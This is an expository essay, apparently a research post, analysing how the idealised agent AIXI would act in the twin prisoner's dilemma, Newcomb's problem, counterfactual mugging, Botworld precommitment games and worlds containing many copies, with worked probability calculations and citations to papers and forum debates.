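AIXI doesn't have to wait for irregular moves, because it can try cooperating once to see what happens. Suppose m rounds remain, including the test, and the only rival to the mirror program is "always defects". If the mirror program is right, the test reveals this, and AIXI gets 2 points in each of the m rounds. If the rival is right, AIXI gets 0 in the test round and 1 in each of the others. If it never tests, it gets m points in either case. So

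$$V(\text{test}) = 2m\,d + (m-1)(1-d), \qquad V(\text{no test}) = m$$

and the test pays when

$$m\,d > 1-d.$$

The left side is the expected gain of one point a round, and the right side the expected loss of one point in the test. With one round left, d must exceed 1/2, as before. With nine rounds left, it must exceed only 1/10. At odds of 1 to 1,024, AIXI needs more than 1,024 remaining rounds. Waiting doesn't help, because during mutual defection the odds don't change while m gets smaller.

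If testing cooperation is worthwhile for one agent, it is worthwhile for the other, so both cooperate in the same round. Each gets 2 and sees the other cooperate, as if its own move had caused the other's. This refutes the program "always defects". Since there were only two programs to consider, d jumps to 1 and both agents cooperate until the end.

With AIXI's full set of programs, a single test is weaker evidence, because "defects k times, then cooperates" also fits the result. That program is longer than "always defects" only by the bits needed to specify k. Specifying k takes very few bits if the test comes after three rounds. If the test comes after about a thousand rounds, it takes around ten bits, enough to raise odds of 1 to 1,024 to about even. The early tests that the formula favours are therefore the least informative.

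After a period of mutual cooperation, AIXI may also have reason to test defection, since the other player might cooperate whatever happens. If so, AIXI would gain a point in every remaining round by defecting. A trial defection is therefore worthwhile when m(1 − d) > d, which can hold even if d is well above 1/2. The copy defects in the same round, both get 1, and the hypothesis "cooperates from now on" fails too. As long as the agents stay exactly symmetric, every such switch raises d. Roughly, the mirror program becomes the leading hypothesis once the agents' shared record of moves takes more bits to describe than the mirror rule does.

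The symmetry is fragile, though. If one robot's camera faces the door and the other's faces a window, their histories differ and their moves may eventually differ too. A single mismatch refutes the mirror program. A looser version, "the other player usually does what I do", can survive, but it needs extra bits to encode each exception. If the moves match in 90% of rounds, it needs about 0.47 bits a round, still less than the full bit an action-independent program needs to encode irregular moves. A 90% match rate is also above the 75% that makes cooperation worthwhile at these payoffs.

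### How this differs from reciprocity

Repeated play allows a more familiar kind of cooperation, based on fear of retaliation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that equilibria other than joint defection can appear when the game repeats forever. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) lists strategies that maintain cooperation, including tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's previous move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. In the 2017 paper's experiments, programs that learned by playing against themselves failed to find such strategies, even under very favourable conditions.

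AIXI can represent retaliation by any opponent, whether or not it is a copy, because AIXI's current action is an input and the opponent's response arrives in a later percept. Against a grim-trigger player with m rounds left, defecting at once earns 3 + (m − 1) = m + 2 points. Cooperating until the last round and defecting there earns 2(m − 1) + 3 = 2m + 1 points. Cooperation is therefore better in every round except the last.

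The two kinds of cooperation differ in the last round. No retaliation can follow it, so a player that cooperates only to avoid retaliation will defect there. Defection can then spread to earlier rounds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses grim-trigger players that also defect after a fixed round, whatever their opponent has done. A player that expects its opponent to start defecting at a certain round may do best to start one round earlier. Under the mirror program, cooperation earns one point more than defection even in the final round.

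A copy also differs from a tit-for-tat player in timing, because it matches the agent's move in the same round instead of the next one. So if two copies both test cooperation after a run of mutual defection, each sees the other cooperate, which rules out both "the other player always defects" and "the other player repeats my previous move".

Some of the standard theory of repeated games excludes the mirror program by assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian players studied by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in the 1990s, whose models assume that no other player's current move depends on their own. AIXI's hypotheses have no such restriction, so results showing that these players approach a Nash equilibrium don't establish what AIXI would do.

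### What AIXI never finds out

When two copies defect forever, each correctly learns that defecting gives a reward of 1. The mirror program predicts that cooperating would have given 2, and "always defects" predicts 0, but neither agent collects data on which prediction is right. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes this limit in general: AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but usually not the value of those it doesn't. Even the result for actions it takes assumes that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that a world containing a second AIXI is not.

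They also describe how, in general reinforcement learning, an agent can plan using false beliefs about untried actions and never correct them, because no observation contradicts them. With twins, people disagree about which belief is wrong. In the formal model that Wyeth and colleagues use, a player's environment depends on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own. By that standard, the mirror program is a false description that happens to fit, and a causal decision theorist could call cooperation based on it a superstition, even though cooperating earns 2 points a round instead of 1. On Hofstadter's view, the mirror program is right about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

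The dogmatic prior shows how badly AIXI can do when it doesn't test its beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* builds this prior by adding a threatening environment to an ordinary universal prior. The environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of programs as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. While AIXI follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture give the same predictions, so experience never weakens AIXI's belief in the threat.

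Let the chosen policy be "always defect", and scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that mutual defection gives 1/3 a round. In the paper's construction with a tolerance of 0.01, the threat has about 99% of the weight. Deviating then has an average value of at most about 0.01 a round, so AIXI keeps defecting as long as it expects more than that from defection. The inequality for a worthwhile test no longer applies, because AIXI now expects to lose all its future reward by testing, rather than one point. It therefore won't try cooperating, however many rounds remain.

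The paper calls the universal machine behind this prior unnatural, but it finds no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One might require that each machine can imitate the other with a short interpreter. By the paper's bounds, an interpreter of only about seven bits lets the dogmatic machine imitate the ordinary one at this tolerance. The length of the interpreter that lets the ordinary machine imitate the dogmatic one depends partly on the chosen policy, and "always defect" is a very simple policy.

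The same freedom can produce cooperation. One of the paper's lemmas shows that mixing any computable environment into a universal prior gives another universal prior. If the mirror program gets 99% of the weight, AIXI cooperates with its copy in a single round, with no experience. So no theorem can establish that AIXI defects against its copy on every universal machine, or that it cooperates on every one.

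A possible remedy is to make the agent explore more. The paper discusses BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's variant of AIXI with added exploration. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. If copies explore in the same rounds, they see their moves match and d can rise, but if each tosses its own coin to decide when to explore, their moves soon differ and the mirror program fails.

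### Could a trainer produce cooperation?

A comment under *AIXI and Existential Despair* suggests that the right history might lead an approximation of AIXI to cooperate with its copy, even though the prior doesn't. The approximation, called A, is computable and runs on a machine inside the world. Some of its hypotheses are programs, called B, that contain a description of the whole world, including A. Such a program takes a possible output of A as given, derives what logically follows for the rest of the world, and prints the resulting percept. If A gave B enough weight, A would act like an updateless agent. B would also keep its weight, because it predicts A's real percepts correctly.

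In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, B plays the same role as the mirror program. If A cooperates, everything that runs the same computation in the same situation cooperates too. The commenter concludes that some state of knowledge, or some initial record of observations and rewards, would probably make AIXI cooperate with its copies, and calls this unexpected.

The post suggests that rewarding A for making the choices an updateless agent would make might teach it to behave that way, but doubts that this could make it believe B. The doubt is reasonable. A trainer who gives extra reward for cooperating with the copy changes the payoffs of the game, and AIXI can learn that cooperation brings extra reward without connecting its move to the copy's. It may go back to defecting when it expects the extra reward to end. A more useful training history would contain many matching moves that are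 hard to describe with action-independent programs. The commenter replied that the point was instead mainly that experience will never refute programs like B.

This weakens the February 2011 claim that two identical AIXI agents would defect. AIXI still doesn't search for ambient dependence, but the mirror program makes such a dependence explicit, so the agents would defect only if programs like it had too little weight.

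They probably have too little at a first meeting in a physical world. The post supposes that describing how an agent's outputs control a wire takes 10,000 bits. Even if connecting the same outputs to the copy's wire took only 100 bits, a test of cooperation would be worthwhile only with more than 2^100 (about 10^30) rounds left. The commenter also did not claim that AIXI would learn to cooperate on its own.

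## What does AIXI do in Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. Action-independent and action-dependent programs can again both fit AIXI's history, because AIXI sees what is in the closed box only after choosing. We therefore can't work out AIXI's choice from its definition without knowing how the weight is divided between the two kinds of program.

### A threshold of one in a thousand

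Let p be the share of the weight on action-dependent programs, and let f be the fraction of the remaining weight on programs in which the box is already full. With the usual sums, the two choices have these values in dollars:

$$V(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000{,}000\,f(1-p)$$

$$V(\text{both}) = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,f(1-p)$$

The terms with f are the same in both lines, so AIXI's beliefs about a box whose contents don't depend on its choice don't affect what it chooses. AIXI takes one box exactly when 1,000,000p is more than 1,000, that is, when p is above 0.001. The corresponding threshold in the prisoner's dilemma was one half.

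AIXI therefore takes one box even if the best action-dependent program is almost ten bits longer than its only rival. At nine bits longer, p is 1/513 and AIXI still takes one box. At ten, p is 1/1,025 and it takes both by a narrow margin. A different universal machine could easily shift the lengths by more than this, so two versions of AIXI with the same experience might choose differently.

The threshold is the amount in the open box divided by the amount in the closed one. With $999,999 in the open box, AIXI would take both unless it was almost certain that the closed box's contents depended on its choice. The predictor's accuracy matters much less. If the action-dependent programs describe a predictor that is right with probability a, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.001/(2a − 1), which is about 0.00102 for 99% accuracy and 0.005 for 60%.

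There are also reverse programs, in which the box is full exactly when AIXI takes both. AIXI takes one box only if the share of the ordinary action-dependent programs exceeds the share of the reverse ones by more than 0.001. Before AIXI has any evidence about the predictor, the two kinds may be about equally long and roughly cancel out, in which case AIXI takes both boxes. To take one box, it needs evidence that favours the ordinary programs over the reverse ones.

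### Are the contents fixed?

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) stipulates that in Newcomb's problem the prediction has already been made and the agent knows every aspect of the scenario. AIXI can acquire this knowledge only through percepts that leave most of the weight on the right programs. In an online discussion, commenters disagreed about which programs those would be.

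One side argued that AIXI takes both boxes. The problem stipulates that the money is already in the box or not, so an agent that understands this should give most of its weight to programs in which the contents are fixed before it chooses. Taking both boxes is better in all of those programs. A program that computes the contents from the choice would amount to backwards causation or magic, and would need extra code to exempt this one box from ordinary physics. The predictor can follow the same argument, so it leaves the box empty. AIXI may work this out too and take both boxes knowing that it will get only $1,000.

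The other side replied that AIXI's formula allows a program to use the action symbol anywhere, even in its description of the beginning of the universe. In a deterministic universe, a different choice today requires a different initial state. A predictor that examined the initial state could foresee the choice without influence running backwards in time. On this view, a program describes the situation correctly if it sets the initial state from AIXI's action and derives both the prediction and the choice from that state.

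Such programs are possible, but under the chronological condition, they must print everything AIXI sees on the way to the boxes before they read its choice. A program therefore can't use the choice to set up its initial state. It has to read the choice and then fill in a past that agrees with both the choice and the percepts it has already printed. The prediction must also leave no trace that AIXI could notice before it chooses, such as a smile on the predictor's face or a difference in the weight of the box.

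The two-boxing side was right that this takes extra code, but wrong to think AIXI could observe that the contents are fixed. Watching a closed box sit untouched for a week doesn't rule out a program in which the contents depend on AIXI's later choice. Only the program's length counts against it. Such a program gains on its rivals only from data that they get wrong or need more bits to describe. One commenter on the one-boxing side missed this. He or she thought that the extra code would take less than a hundred bits, and that AIXI could overcome such a penalty in a fraction of a second, because a camera delivers hundreds of bits of new information. If that information is random, both kinds of program have to store it, so both lose the same amount of weight. With a penalty anywhere near a hundred bits and no data that favors the action-dependent program, AIXI takes both boxes.

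Another participant argued that AIXI takes one box by definition, because "enough evidence" for Newcomb's problem must mean that most of the weight is on histories in which AIXI's choice matches the box's contents. He calculated the value of one-boxing from the histories in which AIXI takes one box, and the value of two-boxing from those in which it takes both. That would be correct if AIXI's programs predicted its actions, but they receive the actions as input, so a program in which the box is full counts towards both values with the same weight. His calculation fits Joint AIXI, the variant that treats its own actions as evidence.

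The commenters also disagreed about repeated play. One expected AIXI to learn quickly to take one box, and another thought it might be a very long time before AIXI found one-boxing worth trying. Suppose m rounds remain and the only rival hypothesis is that the closed box is always empty. A trial of one-boxing costs $1,000 if the rival is right, and otherwise shows AIXI how to earn an extra $999,000 in every round. The trial is worthwhile when

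$$p > \frac{1}{999\,m+1}.$$

For m = 1 this is the earlier threshold of 0.001. With 1,000 rounds left, p needs to be only about one in a million, so the action-dependent program can be almost 20 bits longer than its rival. If it is 100 bits longer, AIXI needs about 10^27 rounds. So either commenter could be right, depending on how long the extra code is.

In another example, AIXI has reasons to vary its choices. It lives in a house and gets a reward in every cycle when the house contains at least a dollar. It plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that is always right. Sometimes it wants the million, and sometimes it prefers to keep less money in the house because of burglars. An action-independent program has to reproduce these changing preferences to get the box's contents right, while an action-dependent program can read the choice from its input.

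Critics objected that an agent that doesn't always seek the money isn't facing Newcomb's problem, and that the program would need extra code to recognise each new round and identify the relevant action. The first objection is fair for the rounds in which AIXI avoids the money, but those rounds still provide evidence for the rounds in which it seeks it. The code for recognising rounds lengthens the program only once, whereas an action-independent program gets longer with every irregular choice. As in repeated play against a copy, this works only if AIXI's choices are hard to predict from its percepts.

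### A thousand correct predictions

The two-boxing side proposed an experiment that gives AIXI excellent evidence about the predictor before AIXI has ever played. AIXI watches 1,000 other agents play. Each time, it sees the predictor put the million in the closed box or leave it empty, then sees the player choose, and the prediction is always right. AIXI can see its own boxes the whole time, and nobody touches them before its turn to play.

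The one-boxing side pointed out that these observations strongly favour a link between prediction and choice. If about half the players take one box, in no particular order, a program that stores predictions and choices separately needs about 2,000 bits. A program that stores each result once and uses it for both needs about 1,000, so its weight is greater by a factor of 2^1000. The two-boxing side accepted this calculation. The saving shrinks to about 470 bits if only a tenth of the players take one box, and almost disappears if they all make the same choice.

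This evidence doesn't automatically carry over to AIXI, because the other players' choices are events inside the environment program, while AIXI's choice is an input to it. In the experiment, AIXI sees the money go in before each player chooses, so the program has to determine that player's choice in advance, from a stored list or by simulating the player. It can't do this for AIXI's choice, because it hasn't read that input yet. On AIXI's turn, the program can still take the box's contents from the list, or from a simulation of the machine in the room, but the contents are then independent of AIXI's action. To make the contents depend on the action, the program would have to switch to a new procedure that leaves the box undetermined until AIXI chooses. That switch takes extra code, and none of the 1,000 games provides evidence for it.

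The argument is weaker if AIXI sees inside each closed box only after the player has opened it. One short rule then covers every game: the closed box is full if the player left the open box alone, and empty otherwise. AIXI is a player too, and its action symbol controls its hands, so the rule applies to it without a special case. Programs that describe a physical predictor studying the players' characters also fit the observations, and a program with the short rule needs extra bits to treat these boxes differently from all the other boxes in the world. But it needs those bits only once, the predictor's method may also take many bits to describe, and p only has to reach 0.001. AIXI could well take one box in this version, although people might consider the two set-ups the same problem.

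### Predicting an agent that no program can compute

Another argument for one-boxing relies on AIXI being incomputable. If no program can compute what AIXI will do, it seems a program can represent a successful predictor of AIXI only by reading AIXI's action.

The two-boxing side answered that a predictor doesn't have to run the formula. Anyone can predict that AIXI will win at chess if AIXI has learned the rules and is rewarded for winning. In the same way, a predictor might reason that AIXI will treat the contents of the boxes as fixed, find that taking both yields more in either case, and take both. A very short program can contain the prediction "AIXI takes both boxes".

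The answer is correct but incomplete. Incomputability means that no program can predict every choice AIXI makes in every possible history, and Newcomb's problem requires predicting only one choice. But the predictor's reasoning assumes that p is below 0.001. If p is above 0.001, AIXI takes one box, and an equally short program can contain that prediction. To know which prediction is right, the predictor has to compare p with 0.001, and p is a ratio of two sums over infinitely many programs. A rough argument is enough when p is far from 0.001, but when p is close, there may be no way to tell which prediction is right.

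The outcome also depends on what the predictor does when it can't tell what the agent will choose. One commenter imagined a cautious predictor that simulates the agent's code for a long but finite time, and fills the box only if the simulation definitely takes one box. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so if it has an accurate model of this predictor, it can work out that the simulation will run out of time, conclude that the box is empty, and take both boxes.

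The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), gives a different reason for taking one box, also based on the difficulty of prediction. A person could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to amount to another copy of the person. As in Wyeth's argument about simulated agents, someone thinking about the boxes can't rule out being the simulation, whose choice does cause the box to be full or empty.

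For AIXI, this story corresponds to a program that feeds the action symbol to two bodies, a simulated one that determines the contents of the opaque box and a real one that collects the money. Such a program makes the contents depend on the action, and the simulation explains this physically without backwards causation. However, the program needs additional bits to specify the second place where the symbol enters the world, as it did for the copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and no computer in a computable world could simulate AIXI exactly.

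### When AIXI can see the money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor still fills the second box only if it predicts that the player will leave the first. AIXI's choice is much easier to work out here. The machine has to print the contents as part of a percept before it reads the choice, so no environment program can make them depend on the choice. The weight p, which mattered in the ordinary version, is therefore zero.

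If AIXI sees the million, it compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both. If it sees an empty box, it compares $0 for one box with $1,000 for both. It takes both boxes in either case. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so AIXI gets $1,000.

The chronological condition fixes what AIXI has already seen, but what happens after the choice can still vary. A commenter described a program that settles on a prediction and then runs forever without printing anything if AIXI's choice doesn't match it. When AIXI can see that the glass box is full, such a program pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and contributes nothing to the value of taking both. If programs like this had slightly more than 0.000999 of the weight, AIXI would leave the $1,000 behind. The two-boxing side asked what evidence could justify the rule about running forever, since the same program without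 it is shorter and predicts the same percepts. Programs that run forever when AIXI takes one box are also possible and may be about as short, in which case the two effects mostly cancel. So AIXI takes both glass boxes, provided it expects to receive the money it can see.

AIXI does much better if it learns about the game before the predictor examines it, because its earlier actions can causally influence the prediction. For instance, it could pay someone to weld the first box shut, which would be worth any price below $999,000. Merely resolving to take one box wouldn't help, because AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose the action that looks best in every later cycle.

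### Counterfactual mugging

The coin toss in counterfactual mugging makes AIXI's answer even clearer. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 after heads. Before the toss, an agent with a policy of paying expects half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while an agent with a policy of refusing expects $0.

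AIXI sees the coin land heads and discards every program in which it landed tails. In the programs that remain, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so AIXI refuses. Action-dependent programs help in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but not here, because the $10,000 belongs to a history in which the coin landed tails. In that history, nobody asks AIXI for money, so the environment program never receives the symbol for "pay". A program might predict what AIXI would have done after heads by imitating it, but it couldn't read the answer from its input.

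AIXI would still pay if it expected the payment to bring later rewards. If the predictor plays repeatedly and judges agents by their record, paying $100 today can earn $10,000 in a later round, and AIXI's programs can represent this as an ordinary effect of an action. Even without such a record, AIXI would pay if it gave more than 1% of the weight to programs in which paying now produces $10,000 later. It loses this reason to pay if it is confident that the game happens only once.

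### Environments that react to the policy

Counterfactual mugging rewards an agent for its policy, but AIXI's programs can react only to the actions that AIXI takes. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, shows how much this restriction protects AIXI. He divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions, and assumes that the belief-forming part is never completely certain what the other will decide. He calls a decision bad if the belief-forming part expects a higher reward given some other decision.

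His first theorem is that in some problems with n options, any such agent expects to decide badly with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The proof uses n closed boxes and a predictor that knows the agent's beliefs. The agent's probabilities for its own choices add up to 1, so there is at least one box it expects to choose with probability 1/n or less. The predictor puts the reward in the first such box. The agent can work out which box this is and knows that choosing any other would be bad, but by its own estimate it will probably choose another. With ten boxes, it gives itself a probability of at least 90% of choosing badly.

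This theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework rules out the predictor. Given the past and the current action, the percept in AIXI's model can't depend on AIXI's policy or on how likely AIXI was to take that action. Hoang doesn't consider this an advantage, because a real agent is part of the world, and other parts of the world can analyse it and use what they find to set its rewards.

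If someone did this to AIXI, it would never win. AIXI doesn't randomise, so a predictor that knew its choice could always put the reward in one of the other nine boxes. After enough rounds, AIXI would probably settle on the short program "every box is empty", which fits everything it has seen but is wrong, because one box held the reward each time.

Hoang also studies a Newcomb predictor that has all of the player's data and some more. The predictor calculates a probability ω that the player will take one box, and fills the closed box with that probability. If q is the player's own probability of taking one box, his assumptions and the usual sums imply that the player expects more from one-boxing when

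$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\omega)}{q(1-q)} > 0.001.$$

The left side is the fraction of the player's uncertainty about her own choice that the predictor's extra data would remove. If the predictor knows nothing more than she does, this fraction is 0 and taking both boxes is better. If the predictor knows everything about her choice, the fraction is 1. The number 0.001 appears again, but here it measures what the predictor knows. His player treats her decision as evidence about the predictor's data, which AIXI doesn't do.

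In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues drop AIXI's restriction and let transitions and rewards depend directly on the policy. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If other drivers know that a type of car drives cautiously, they may cut in front of it more often, even on a day when it drives aggressively. The car's policy then affects its journey independently of its actions that day.

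In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy takes only the closed box with probability x, and the closed box holds 10 with the same probability. The open box holds 5. For a given policy, taking one box has an expected reward of 10x and taking both has 10x + 5, so taking both is always better by 5. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is 5 + 5x, which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes only the closed box.

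Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate for all actions and its policy converges, it converges to a "strongly ratifiable" policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes, so the learner ends up with a reward of 5 when it could have had 10. If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for them may stay wrong, and a weaker result applies that also allows it to settle on taking one box.

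Some learners never converge on a policy. In "Death in Damascus", Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits for it there. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the action that looks best except for occasional random experiments, so it never chooses the two cities with equal probability and can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a game with three actions in which "softmax" learners, whose probability of taking an action rises smoothly with how good it looks, fail to converge. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, their simulated ε-greedy learners kept switching between actions, staying with each for longer and longer periods. They suspect that even the long-run frequencies of the actions don't converge in this game,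 but have no proof.

AIXI would probably do better than these learners in their Newcomb's problem, because it doesn't experiment at random. An ε-greedy learner that usually takes one box will sometimes take both as a random experiment. The box is then almost always full, because its contents depend on the learner's usual behaviour, so the learner gets nearly 15 on average and learns that taking both is better. AIXI's formula determines its action for each history, so a predictor that knows its policy also foresees its trials. AIXI therefore gets 10 whenever it takes one box and 5 whenever it takes both. A program in which the reward depends only on the action fits this experience perfectly, although the true environment responds to the policy. So AIXI can learn to take one box if enough rounds remain to make a trial worthwhile.

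Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. They model this setup as an ordinary decision process in which the reward depends only on the action, which is also how an action-dependent program describes it.

### The Precommitment game

In Newcomb's problem, AIXI can at least choose the action that pays best, but researchers at MIRI designed a game in which no available action wins the large reward. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid of cells in which robots run programs stored in numbered registers. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, is in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player's score is the value of everything held by robots in the left cell.

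Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if it is sure that Rob will keep the bargain. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, so it inspects Rob's first eight registers instead. It drops its cargo only if they contain a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo and then wait. To win, Rob has to visit Omega, replace its own program with the required one, pick up the $100 cargo and take it home.

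A tiny program written for the purpose does all this. AIXItl can't, however large it is or however often it plays, because its actions go only to Rob's output register and can't change the registers that hold its program. The designers say the same would be true of full AIXI in a version of Botworld that could run it. In this game, how AIXI divides weight between environment programs makes no difference, because even if it learned exactly how Omega works, it would have no action that satisfies Omega.

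Several readers objected that the game tests how the robot is wired rather than how intelligent AIXItl is. If the designers had connected AIXItl's output to the program registers, it could have written the program that Omega wanted. The designers replied that the machine would stop being AIXItl the first time it changed itself, so Hutter's guarantees would no longer apply. Another reader thought that a beginner able to rewrite its own program would probably replace it with something useless long before it understood the game, and that the tiny program wins only because its author already knew the rules.

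In the best of the objections, a reader suggested running AIXItl on a virtual machine inside Rob. Each of AIXItl's actions would be a complete program for the robot. Rob would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program to the end and then restore the backup. AIXItl would still choose actions and receive percepts, so its definition would stay the same. Omega's test seems to allow this, because the last of the eight registers may start any code once the wait is over, including code that restores the backup. The reader admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega might forbid backups. But the design undermines the claim that no machine running AIXItl can win, and suggests that AIXItl's failure depends on which parts of the robot its actions can affect.

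In another proposed game, Rob can cooperate or carry out an exploit that takes a great deal of computation to find. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can measure Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, even cooperating, so it always heats up and gets 1.

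A reader objected that people couldn't win such games either, since nobody can will their brain to stop giving off heat or to become a fixed list of commands. The designers answered that an ideal agent shouldn't be excused for a limitation because humans share it. The heat game is the harder of the two for AIXItl, because better access to its registers wouldn't help. It would have to choose to think less, and its formula doesn't include that as an action.

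## Does AIXI count a world several times if it contains several copies?

According to the 2011 comment, AIXI also counts a world once for every copy of the agent in it, so if a coin toss decides whether a crowd of identical agents or a single one is created, AIXI chooses the action that is best for the crowd.

Suppose the crowded branch has 1,024 agents, and each agent can press a button. Pressing gives an agent a reward of 1 if it is in the crowd and −100 if it is alone. If AIXI considers the branches equally likely, the expected reward for pressing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5, so it does not press. If it counts the crowded branch 1,024 times, the expected reward is (1,024 − 100)/1,025, or about 0.9, so it presses. AIXI's choice depends on how its programs pick out one agent among many.

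### A world and an address

In an environment program that simulates a whole world, the address is the part that specifies where AIXI's actions enter and where its percepts come out. If a world contains 1,024 agents with the same experiences so far, at least 1,024 programs fit AIXI's history. These programs share the same description of the world but have different addresses.

Hutter, who invented AIXI, divides theories of physics in the same way. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), he argues that a theory of the universe predicts nothing for an observer until it also specifies where the observer is. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises his rule as choosing the complete theory in which the descriptions of the universe and the observer's location have the smallest total length.

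One of Hutter's examples shows why a theory's length has to include the address. A very short program can print the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe. But specifying where the record begins takes about as many bits as writing it out, so this "theory of everything" doesn't compress the record.

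For AIXI, the total weight of a world w is therefore

$$W(w)=2^{-\ell(w)}\sum_{k}2^{-\ell(a_k)}$$

where ℓ(w) is the length of the world's description and the sum runs over every address a that leads to an agent with AIXI's history. An agent with several addresses contributes several terms. The 2011 charge amounts to the claim that this sum grows in proportion to the number of agents.

People were arguing about the sum years before the charge was made. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a formula in which the probability of finding yourself in a universe is proportional to that universe's prior probability, as long as it contains you. A reader objected on a mailing list that the formula ignored the number of copies. If the priors are similar, the reader wrote, an open universe with infinitely many copies of a person is surely infinitely more likely than a closed universe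 with none.

Schmidhuber replied that copies count separately only if something distinguishes them, such as their surroundings. Each copy can then have its own hypothesis, a pair consisting of a universe and an observer. The pair is more complex than the universe alone because it takes information to tell one copy from another. His reply rightly focuses on this extra information, but it leaves open how much complexity the information adds.

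### How much 1,024 copies add

The following illustrative calculations use invented lengths and are not published results. They compare a world with one copy to a world with 1,024 copies, and assume that the two worlds' descriptions are equally long.

Suppose an address has the form "the k-th observer matching this description". The description is the same in both worlds, but in the crowded world the program also has to specify k, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024. Each of the 1,024 copies therefore has 1/1,024 of the lone copy's weight. Their combined weight equals the lone copy's, so the coin stays at 50% and AIXI doesn't press the button.

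Now suppose an address is a 40-bit coordinate that specifies a position directly, so its length doesn't depend on whether there are copies elsewhere. One copy contributes 2^(-40) and 1,024 copies together contribute 2^(-30), which makes the crowded world's total 1,024 times as large. The charge that AIXI counts a world several times is therefore correct for these addresses. AIXI gives the crowded branch a probability of about 99.9% and presses.

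The universal prior includes both kinds of program, so their weights have to be added. If the description takes 20 bits, the ratio of the crowded world's total to the other's is

$$\frac{2^{-20}+1{,}024\cdot 2^{-40}}{2^{-20}+2^{-40}}\approx 1.001$$

The description is 20 bits shorter than the coordinate, so it has about a million times the weight, and the 1,024-fold growth of the coordinate part hardly shows. The crowded branch ends up with a probability of 50.02%. The result is very sensitive to the length of the description:

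| Length of the description | Growth from 1,024 copies, with 40-bit coordinates |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.001 times |
| 30 bits | 2.0 times |
| 40 bits | 512.5 times |
| 50 bits | 1,023 times |

There is also an upper limit on how much copies can raise a world's weight. No admissible program is the beginning of another, so the addresses for a given world description must obey the same rule. By the Kraft inequality, their weights therefore sum to at most 1. If the shortest address in the uncrowded world has s bits, that world's sum is at least 2^(-s), so adding copies can multiply it by at most 2^s. With a 20-bit address the limit is about a million, even for infinitely many copies. This answers the reader on the mailing list, because infinitely many copies can't make a world infinitely more likely. But the limit is very high when s is large. If the shortest way to find one agent in a huge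 universe takes 200 bits, the limit is about 10^60.

A LessWrong post on the subject initially left out this limit. It assumed that "I am person number n" takes about log₂ n bits to say, which gives person n a weight of 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... up to n = one trillion is about 28, so a world with a trillion copies would be about 28 times as likely as a world with one. The post noted the odd consequence that a world with a trillion trillion copies would be only about twice as likely as a world with a trillion, though it has a trillion times as many.

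Commenters pointed out the mistake: a binary number doesn't mark its own end, so the program needs extra bits to show where the number stops. With these bits included, the weights add up to at most a constant. One commenter preferred to use a fixed 40 bits for each of the trillion copies, which makes their total weight equal to that of a single copy.

Other commenters argued that the density of copies matters rather than their number, because a larger world needs longer coordinates. If copies are spread evenly through space, three more bits of coordinate cover eight times the volume and eight times as many copies, but each copy's weight falls by a factor of eight, so the total stays the same. In the earlier example, a world that is 1,024 times as big at the same density needs 50-bit coordinates, and 1,024 × 2^(-50) is 2^(-40) again. The total grows only if the extra copies fit into the same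 space. The objection is therefore strongest for a coin that decides whether to fill one warehouse with robots or leave a single robot there, and much weaker for a comparison between a large universe and a small one.

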